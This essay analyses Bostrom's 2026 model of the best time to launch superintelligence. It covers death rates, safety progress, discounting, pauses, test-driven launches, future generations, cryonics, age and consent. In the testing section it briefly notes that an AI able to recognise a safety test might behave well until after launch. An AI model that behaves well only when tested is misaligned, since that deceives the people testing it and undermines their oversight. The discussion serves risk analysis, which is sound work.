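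If medicine lowered individual death rates, selfish people would become more patient. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.18% a year. At an annual death rate of 1%, a selfish person values a benefit a century from now 31% as much as one today. At a death rate of 0.07%, they value it 78% as much, and extinction risk accounts for nearly three-quarters of their remaining impatience. As the death rate approaches zero, a selfish person comes to value the future as much as someone devoted to their descendants does.

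The paradox in the title is that a greater danger of extinction can weaken the case for preventing it. When people learn that extinction is more likely, they expect a shorter future and have less reason to invest in it. Surviving one disaster is worth much less if another will probably follow. The effect would be largest for long-lived people. Someone with a death rate of 0.07% a year can expect about 400 more years if the extinction risk is 0.18% a year, but only 93 if it is 1%. With a death rate of 1%, the drop is from 85 years to 50.

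But Growiec and Prettner don't model how much to spend on prevention, and in Jones's spending model the effect goes the other way. Doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises the optimal share of GDP to spend on prevention from 15.8% to 23.2%. The risk in his model lasts only a decade, so people who survive it can expect a long future, whereas the risk in Growiec and Prettner's model never ends. They accept an exception to the paradox when people believe a measure will lower the extinction risk for years to come, because the measure then also makes people more patient. For someone who no longer aged, cutting a lasting risk from 1% a year to 0.18% would add about 300 years of expected life.

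## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom looks for the launch date that is best for existing people. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but the main drawback in his model is that some people would die before a cure for ageing arrives, which Houlden's model leaves out. Bostrom first counts expected years of life, then adjusts for impatience, better quality of life and dislike of risk.

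The model leaves out future generations and anything Bostrom considers "arcane", such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds or the chance that we live in a simulation. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth working out separately. A result of "launch now" means only that launching now is best for existing people if the model's assumptions hold.

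### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it, than like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. A roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, and has nothing to gain from firing it. Without the operation, the heart patient can expect to live for several months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

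The comparison is fair in one important way, because everyone alive today will die if medicine stays as it is. But most people aren't months from death. A healthy 30-year-old is more like a patient with a slow disease that will probably kill them in about 50 years, who could wait quite a while for a better surgeon. The analogy therefore supports having the operation at some point more strongly than it supports having it soon.

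### Launching now or never

With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, launching superintelligence today gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the probability of catastrophe, *x*, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

His general formula also allows for a change in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when:

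(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

Rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence doesn't stop ageing and adds only 20 years to the usual 40. The highest risk worth taking then falls to a third, unless life also gets much better. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, which nobody has invented. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of producing that cure, and otherwise left people with their usual 40 years, the highest risk worth taking would be 77%. With a 1% chance of a cure, it would be 25%.

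Bostrom told one online critic that it could be "highly misleading" to say his model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. The figure is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy. It is also the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the AI is misaligned. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so he thinks the maximum tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

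The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which matters a great deal if, say, the risk is 90% today but researchers could halve it in seven years.

### Deriving the best time to launch

In the timing model, safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by a constant fraction each year. Until the launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The rate falls to 0.07% a year after a successful launch.

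Let *p* be the catastrophe probability if you launch today, and let *r* be the speed at which it is falling. If the risk falls by 10% over a year, *r* is 0.105. It is slightly more than 0.1 because the risk shrinks during the year, so the same proportional fall removes less and less. Waiting a little longer changes your expected years of life in three ways, which are easiest to state per year of waiting:

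- The launch becomes safer. The risk falls by *r* × *p*, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so you gain *rp*/*m*₁.
- You live through the year of waiting, so you gain one year.
- You might die before the launch. The chance of this is *m*₀, and you would lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that you could expect from launching.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are greater than the loss:

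*rp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to the level on the right. With safety progress of 10% a year, that level is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would gain you about 27.5 years from the safer launch and one year from the wait itself, which together balance the 28.5 years you would lose through the chance of dying first.

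If the risk starts at *p*₀, after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Setting this equal to the level at which you should launch gives the formula in Bostrom's appendix, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the answer is zero or negative, you should launch at once.

With 10% yearly progress, a starting risk of 20% gives a wait of about 0.7 years, and a starting risk of 50% gives about 9.4 years. In both cases, launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, because the starting risk affects how long it takes to reach that level but not the level itself. The launch date also stays the same if it is recalculated during the wait. After five of the 9.4 years, the formula gives a remaining wait of 4.4 years.

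Launching immediately at a 50% risk gives a life expectancy of 700 years, while waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. About 21% of people die during the wait, but a person's overall chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%.

When the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, the launch date hardly affects life expectancy. Launching immediately gives 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than a year. Waiting five years would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 12% and lower life expectancy by only about 2%, which would be a small sacrifice for anyone who also cares about future generations.

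The model assumes an annual death rate of 2.5% to produce a life expectancy of 40 years. In reality, about 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, because most people are still far from old age. The model therefore overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 6%, and the wait from a 20% starting risk grows from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

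### Fast and slow safety progress

The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The figures are Bostrom's, except for the second column, which is calculated from his formula, and the 31.4 years, which replaces a misprint that a reader pointed out.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
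|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% or less | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% or less | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% or less | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% or less | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% or less | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

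The optimal wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes so low that there is little left to gain, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves too little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's delay removes only half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5% of people die. From a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by a little under 8% a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3% a year, launching at once is optimal under the formula.

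A short wait means a low risk at launch only when safety progress is fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, a person launches within two years, at a risk of 1%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they launch immediately at a risk of 50%, because in this model they have no better option.

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. Researchers disagree about the probability of catastrophe today, so they can't tell whether it fell by 1% or 10% last year, or whether it rose. Bostrom chose the rates to cover a wide range, and says that some of the extreme ones may be unrealistic. You have to choose a rate to get a launch time from the model, so someone who thinks the risk is 50% and can't decide between the 1% and 10% rows doesn't know whether to launch now or wait nine years.

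### Caring less about later years

Bostrom then adds pure time preference. He keeps this separate from the chance that you won't be alive to enjoy the benefit, since the death rates already include that. If *ρ* (rho) is the yearly discount, the level at which you should launch becomes:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

With a discount of 3% a year, an ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33. A successful launch then makes your remaining life less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without the discount. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

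When safety progress is 10% a year, the discount delays the best launch date only a little. The wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 for a starting risk of 50%, and from eight months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%. The delay is much longer when progress is slow. At 1% a year, the wait rises from zero to 29 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 14 years to 76 for a starting risk of 80%.

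The longest waits in the paper effectively amount to never launching. With a 3% discount, progress of 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 825 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about nine of the 8.3 billion people alive today would live to see the launch.

Psychological ties that weaken by 3% a year would have the same effect as this discount.

### Better lives after the launch

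Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer, which is a reason to launch earlier. The next table assumes a 3% discount rate, safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%. The waits in the first three rows are Bostrom's, and the rest comes from his formula.

| Value of a year after success, compared with now | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% or less | 11.3 years |
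| Twice as good | 25% or less | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 32% or less | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 34% or less | 3.6 years |

Making life after the launch twice as good shortens the best wait by more than four years, but going from ten times as good to 1,000 times shortens it by only about six months. Once life after the launch is good enough, the years before it hardly count, so the best date is the one that gives people the best chance of reaching that life without too much delay. Doubling its quality again roughly doubles the value of every possible launch date, so the best date barely changes.

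As the prize grows without limit, the risk level at which you should launch approaches (*m*₀ + *ρ*)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*), which is 34.3% here. So even an unlimited prize wouldn't justify launching at a 50% risk if the risk is falling by 10% a year, because you would have a better chance of getting the prize by waiting three and a half years.

Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that it shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it. An impatient person has less reason to hurry towards a longer life, because they care less about centuries far in the future, but they also dislike waiting for a better life. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is again 10% a year.

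| Yearly discount | Life after success as good as now | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

How much better life has to be for this reversal depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31, even if life after success is twice as good. If it is ten times as good, discounting shortens the wait here too, from about 12 years with no discount to less than three months at 3%.

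### When each extra year is worth less

So far, the model has treated 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, before any discounting. But many people would rather add ten years to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390. Bostrom allows for this by raising the number of years to a power below one. His main version uses 0.74, so doubling the length of a life makes it only 67% better, and 1,400 years are about 14 times as good as 40.

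There is more evidence for the exponent than for the rates of safety progress. Health economists have estimated it directly, usually finding values between 0.65 and 0.85. But nobody has had to make a real choice about living for centuries, so the estimates may not apply to lives that long. These values also imply fairly mild risk aversion, probably milder than most people's. Someone with an exponent of 0.74 would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, but would accept the same gamble if the chance of dying were just under 40%.

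The table adds one adjustment at a time. The first column of figures compares launching now with never launching, with no safety progress. In the other three, the risk is assumed to fall by 10% a year.

| | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
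| With a 3% discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And extra years worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The answer to "now or never" varies widely from row to row, but the wait from a 50% starting risk stays between about 7 and 11 years. Changing the curve also has little effect on the wait, which is 9.0 years with an exponent of 0.65 and 7.4 years with a different kind of curve that Bostrom tried as a check.

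In the last row, people who dislike risk still launch at a risk of about one in five, because in this model they could also die while waiting.

### Pausing once the system exists

All of these calculations assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. In a more realistic version, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers are still building a system capable enough to launch. In the second, they have the system but choose to pause before deploying it widely. He recognises that launch may be gradual, but expects the same reasoning to apply.

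Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly at the start of the pause. Until then, researchers can study only earlier systems and guess which of their methods will still work on the actual one. Once they have that system, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the safety research. Progress slows again after they have solved the easier problems. The table gives his assumed rates and shows how they would reduce a risk that was 50% when the pause began.

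| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 20% (15%) |
| Very slow progress | no end | 2% | |

The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by nearly half. If the risk fell by a steady 5% a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

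Bostrom works out the best pause for eight scenarios, keeping the 3% discount, the better lives and the diminishing value of extra years. If the system exists today with a risk of 50%, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the third stage, the best pause is 1.3 years and the risk at launch is 26%. If the risk falls by 10% a year in that stage instead, the best pause is 4.1 years and the risk at launch is about 19%. When the risk starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years at either rate. If the system is ten years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, a risk of 50% today falls to 17% by the time it arrives, and the best pause is one year.

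The best policy includes a pause in 44 of the 56 cases the scenarios cover. In 32 of those 44, the pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, ending when one stage gives way to another with slower progress. Bostrom chose when these slowdowns happen. If he had made the burst of fast progress last three years, many of the short pauses would have been longer.

His reasons for expecting a burst are plausible, but nobody has measured how large it would be or how long it would last. It might be small if today's systems already resemble the final one, since researchers would have found most of the easy improvements before the pause. Studying the finished system might also reveal unexpected dangers, which would raise people's estimates of the risk in the first few months.

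The best length of a pause also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. A new anti-ageing drug would lengthen it, while a war or a wave of engineered diseases would shorten it.

### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause makes sense only if you know roughly how dangerous the system is. Another version of Bostrom's model assumes that nobody knows this. The catastrophe probability when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its catastrophe probability at the time.

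By the time of the first test, each possible risk has fallen by a fifth and the average is 40%. A safe system is much more likely to pass than a dangerous one, so a pass lowers the average to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. One result is therefore good evidence of whether the system is very dangerous or fairly safe, but the tests can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best policy is then to let results determine when to launch, instead of setting a date in advance. If the system exists today and later progress is slow, the average wait is 1.4 years when the starting risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years when it was 99%. A fixed pause would be the same length in both cases.

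Compared with the best fixed pause under the same uncertainty, testing raises expected value in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but by no more than 3.6%. In one scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where the system exists today, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom attributes the small gains in expected value partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could also show researchers what to work on next.

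The model may be too optimistic about tests in another way, because it treats each result as an independent sign of how dangerous the system is. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until after the launch, which would make a long series of passes much less reassuring. Testing also helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failure.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

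If a year with the finished system improves its safety much more than a year without it, there is a case for building the system sooner and using some of the time saved for a pause. Bostrom tests this by letting the planner shorten the first phase as well as choose the length of the pause. In many cases, the best launch date is then earlier than it would be with no speed-up and no pause.

Suppose the system is 20 years away, the risk that launching it kills everyone is 50% today, and safety improves by 5% a year until the system exists. If development can't be sped up, the best policy is to pause for 11 months when the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 10%. If the planner could have the system immediately, the best policy would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Despite the higher risk, the early launch gives people a 72% chance of living to benefit,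 compared with 53% for the late one, because at a death rate of 2.5% a year, 3% of people die before the early launch and 41% before the late one.

This result depends on the assumed death rate. If 0.75% of people died each year, the chance of living to benefit would be 77% with the late launch and 73% with the early one. Someone who discounts the future might still prefer to launch early.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly towards a capable system, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and put it into use. The second half matters more in practice, because he thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine when the system arrives, while company leaders or governments may be able to choose what happens next. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly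 designed pause could do more harm than good. The Swedish mathematician Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead*.

A developer acting alone would need a big enough lead over its competitors to follow this advice. Bostrom judged in early 2026 that the leading company was only a few months ahead. That might be enough time for the initial burst of safety progress, but not for a pause of 1.3 years.

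## How the balance of caution and speed changes with the assumptions

The best launch date in Bostrom's model depends on whose deaths count and how often people die while they wait. His basic timing formula is enough to show how much these assumptions matter. If only existing people count, they should wait until the catastrophe probability falls to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. With death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6%. The figures below are new calculations from this formula or small extensions of it, except where another source is cited. They assume the same 10% rate of safety progress unless a different one is given.

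### Longer lives barely change the date

If a successful launch gave people endless life instead of 1,400 years, *m*₁ would fall only from 0.07% to zero, and the risk at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. That risk changes little because a longer life makes dying before the launch, which favours speed, and dying in the launch, which favours caution, worse by the same factor.

| What a successful launch gives people | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
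|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise the usual 40 | 4.9% | 13.4 years | 22.1 years |
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise the usual 40 | 14.8% | 2.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Endless life | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

The date hardly depends on whether people would live for 1,400 years or a million, but it is much more sensitive to whether superintelligence would cure ageing at all. With a starting risk of 20%, someone who gives a cure a 1% chance should wait 13 years, while someone certain of a cure should wait eight months. Doubts about a cure therefore favour caution.

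### Counting future generations

Waiting does much less harm on an impersonal view. People who die during the wait lose their own chance of a long life, but others are born, and humanity can still have a vast future. A delay threatens that future only because something else might wipe humanity out first.

Damon Binder published a rule for this case in 2021. He assumed that an aligned superintelligence would secure humanity's future for good, that a misaligned one would cause extinction, and that the only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and *p* the current catastrophe probability. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by *rp*. It also brings a chance *h* of losing the future that a launch now would secure with probability 1 − *p*. The best time to launch is when these balance:

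*rp* = *h*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

The formula is the same as the one for existing people with endless life after success, except that extinction replaces individual death. If *h* is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months for existing people.

Many compromises are possible between those dates. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader calculated that if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, their best wait from a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to 11 years. The table compares that compromise with the best date on each view.

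| Launch after | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,120 years | 81% |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 1,010 years | 93% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 690 years | 96% |

Giving up the first 10% of life expectancy provides most of the safety that waiting can offer. The next 18 years of delay add only three percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by another 320 years. Someone who gives some weight to both views therefore has a good reason to choose a date close to the one in the middle row. Part of the gap also comes from the model's high death rate. At the world's actual rate, existing people would wait about 11 years for their own sake.

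### What brings the two views closer together

The two views disagree about the date much less when safety improves quickly. The next table starts from a 20% risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for existing people | Best wait on an impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 94% | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The 94% comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026). Its main scenario draws on judgments by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and assumes that a company could halve the danger every 2.9 months by putting all its computing power into safety research. The scenario concerns a monthly danger rather than a single launch, so it translates only roughly into this table. But if safety research could progress at anything like that pace, people with very different moral views could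 agree on a pause of one or two years.

Danger during the wait also brings the best launch dates closer. A pause stops developers from building riskier models, but as Gan points out, the models already in use stay dangerous. If they raised the chance of extinction before the launch to 1% a year, the best wait on an impersonal view would be about eight years instead of 29. Existing people would face this danger on top of their ordinary death rate, so they would do best to launch at once.

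Binder noticed that the gap between the two views could make safety research backfire. A developer who cares only about living people might launch at a 15% risk, even though waiting would be far better for future generations. Publishing a technique that cut the risk from 25% to 15% could therefore trigger a launch. In the simple model, publishing does no harm, because the developer would otherwise have launched about three years later at an 18.6% risk. It could do harm if a government or a more careful rival would have stepped in during those three years.

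### Lower death rates before the launch

People alive today lose less by waiting if fewer of them die during the wait. If ageing drugs cut the death rate before the launch by 90%, from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best time to launch for people alive today would be when the risk has fallen to about 1.7%. If the risk starts at 20%, they would wait about 24 years, almost as long as someone with an impersonal view would.

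No drug can yet make it much safer to wait for superintelligence, but a drug could do so without stopping ageing permanently. By the mortality formula for American men, a 60-year-old has a 53% chance of dying within 24 years. A treatment that cut death rates by 90% at every age would lower that to 7%, although by itself it would lengthen his life by only about 24 years, far too little to count as radical life extension.

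People could decide to wait longer even before the drug exists. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall as superintelligence gets close. New medicines need trials and take years to reach most people, while AI could help someone make a biological weapon or start a war much sooner. In his model with several stages of safety progress, if the system exists today and carries a 20% risk, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months.

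Lower death rates make the best pause longer. If the system exists today with a 50% risk and the death rate immediately drops to 0.07%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. The increase is fairly small because these figures also discount the future by 3% a year, and that discount becomes the main reason to hurry once fewer people are dying. With a discount of 1.5%, the best pause is about 15 years.

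### Cryonics as a substitute

Cryonics might make waiting less harmful, even without any new drug. If doctors preserved the brains of people who died before superintelligence was launched, and it could later revive them, those people might still have very long lives.

The Cryonics Society describes an essay in which the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that brain preservation would relieve the pressure to build dangerous AI quickly. He cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median of 25% that a preserved patient could eventually return to life. These are informed guesses, since nobody has revived a preserved patient.

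If doctors cryonically preserved everyone who died and superintelligence could revive a quarter of them, the best wait with a 20% starting risk would rise from eight months to about three years. Cryonics would have to work for about 85% of people for the wait to reach 24 years, as it does when drugs cut the death rate by 90%.

Brain preservation would also have to be widely used. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve enough of the brain, but he notes that hardly anyone signs up. In leogao's poll, 27% of respondents wanted it. If that share of people used it and it worked for a quarter of them, the best wait would be about 15 months.

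Cryonics makes more sense as a personal choice than as a way to change the launch date. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that his argument for risking death to gain a very long life works just as well for cryonics, which doesn't endanger everyone else. But if you think survival requires keeping the same living brain, cryonics helps you only if doctors can repair yours, not if you are revived as an upload.

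### Fading psychological ties

If psychological ties weaken by 1% a year, the effect on the launch date is the same as that of a 1% yearly discount. The table compares this view with other views of what matters in survival, including the 137-year limit from the Methuselah case.

| What matters in survival | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
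|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same brain, or any unbroken psychological chain | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Psychological ties that weaken by 0.1% a year | 93% | 18.5% | 9 months | 9.4 years |
| Psychological ties that weaken by 1% a year | 69% | 17.3% | 1.4 years | 10.1 years |
| Direct psychological ties that end after 137 years | 70% | 17.7% | 1.2 years | 9.9 years |

Whether people's ties to their future selves fade over time matters a great deal if the only choice is between launching AI now and never launching it. If the launch date can be chosen, ties that weaken by 1% a year delay the best date by less than a year. Fading ties make a long life worth less, which reduces both the loss from launching too early and the loss from dying while waiting, so the two effects largely offset each other.

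In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could take the time to make superintelligence safe. If he is right, estimating a good launch date doesn't require philosophers to settle what matters in survival first.

How strongly people identify with their future selves matters more when safety improves slowly, because the choice is then closer to "now or never". If the risk starts at 80% and falls by just 1% a year, someone with a full stake in their future should wait about 14 years, but someone whose ties to their future self weaken by 1% a year should wait about 39.

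*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar link between patience and risk in a model where AI speeds up economic growth. More patient people accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they care more about the growth that would follow if humanity survives. But they accept less risk if extinction would come only some years after AI takes over, because they care more about the years they would lose.

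### Old and young, sick and healthy

*Superintelligence 27* says the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive now could die before technology saves them. That danger is much greater for some people than for others. The next table uses the mortality formula for American men and assumes that each man cares only about his own life expectancy.

| Age today | Best wait from 20% | Risk at launch | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch |
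|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 years | 1.6% | 28 years | 2.6% |
| 40 | 14 years | 4.5% | 19 years | 6.9% |
| 60 | 5 years | 12% | 10 years | 17% |
| 80 | none | 20% | 2.6 years | 38% |

The young man wants nearly as much caution as someone who cares about all future generations. He is very unlikely to die in the next two decades, so he loses little by waiting while other people make the launch safer. The 80-year-old has a death rate of 5.2%, so waiting is too risky.

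Serious illness matters even more than age. Someone who expects to live for one more year should prefer an immediate launch at any risk below about 90%, assuming the cure arrives at once. If superintelligence took five years to develop treatments and get them to patients, most people with a year to live would die before the treatments reached them, and a fast launch would endanger everyone else without helping those patients.

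Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He also considers whether love for other people would reduce these conflicts, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers.

He worries that the people in charge might never be old or sick enough to want a launch soon. Each generation of healthy leaders could decide to wait a few more decades, then hand the decision to younger people with the same reasons for delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

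### Priority to the worse off

Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick are badly off because they will soon die, and they are least able to wait.

A small example shows the size of the effect. In a population with nine 40-year-old men for every 80-year-old man, a much older mix than the real world's, the best wait from a 20% risk is about nine years if everyone counts equally. It falls to just under six if each 80-year-old counts twice as much. So Bostrom is right that giving priority to people with little time left can shorten the wait considerably.

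But you could say that the 40-year-olds are worse off, because they have had only half as many years of life. If they count double instead, the best wait rises to between 11 and 12 years. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just from having lived for less time so far.

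He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives, which gives both patients an equal claim. He suggests that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 may have the shortest expected lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and much older people have already lived longer than most. This measure would also favour speed in rich countries, though he isn't sure about poor countries, where many children die young. The "full cup" view, which he rejects, would favour the young and a later launch.

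Both patients in Bostrom's example die at 30 without the drug, but a failed launch would kill people of every age, and children would have the shortest lives. His total-length measure doesn't account for this because it ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. You could instead give priority to people whose lives actually turn out to be short, for instance by counting a life four times as long as only twice as good. In the population of 40- and 80-year-olds, the best wait is then between nine and ten years, almost the same as with no priority.

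## Objections to acting on life-expectancy calculations

Launching superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would rather wait, whereas a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own. Life-expectancy calculations can identify the launch date that gives people the most years on average, but they can't settle who may choose the date or whether years of life are all that counts. Critics raised both problems after Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and he replied to many of the critics there.

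### Consent

Häggström thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of the people who would bear it, a position he defended in the 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which Häggström calls shockingly elitist.

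Jan Kulveit, a forum reader, raised the related objection that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a social planner decided when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can help whoever ought to make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge it.

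Calculating life expectancy is defensible, since a doctor can tell patients their odds without deciding for them. But that doesn't justify a company acting on the calculation before asking anyone.

A majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. If 60% of people vote to launch at a 20% risk, the other 40% face that risk against their will. But waiting can also be imposed on people, since someone with a year to live might gladly take the gamble and will die if everyone else votes to wait. No option has everyone's agreement, so a consent rule needs a default, and Häggström's is not to launch. One reason to prefer his default is that voters can reverse a decision to wait, though not for those who die in the meantime.

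A majority vote would probably lead to a late launch even if every voter were selfish. Under the mortality formula for American men, a 40-year-old should wait 14 years if the starting risk is 20%, and a 60-year-old should wait five years. Even if only adults voted, the median voter would be well under 60 and would want to wait much longer than the eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

### What people want besides a long life

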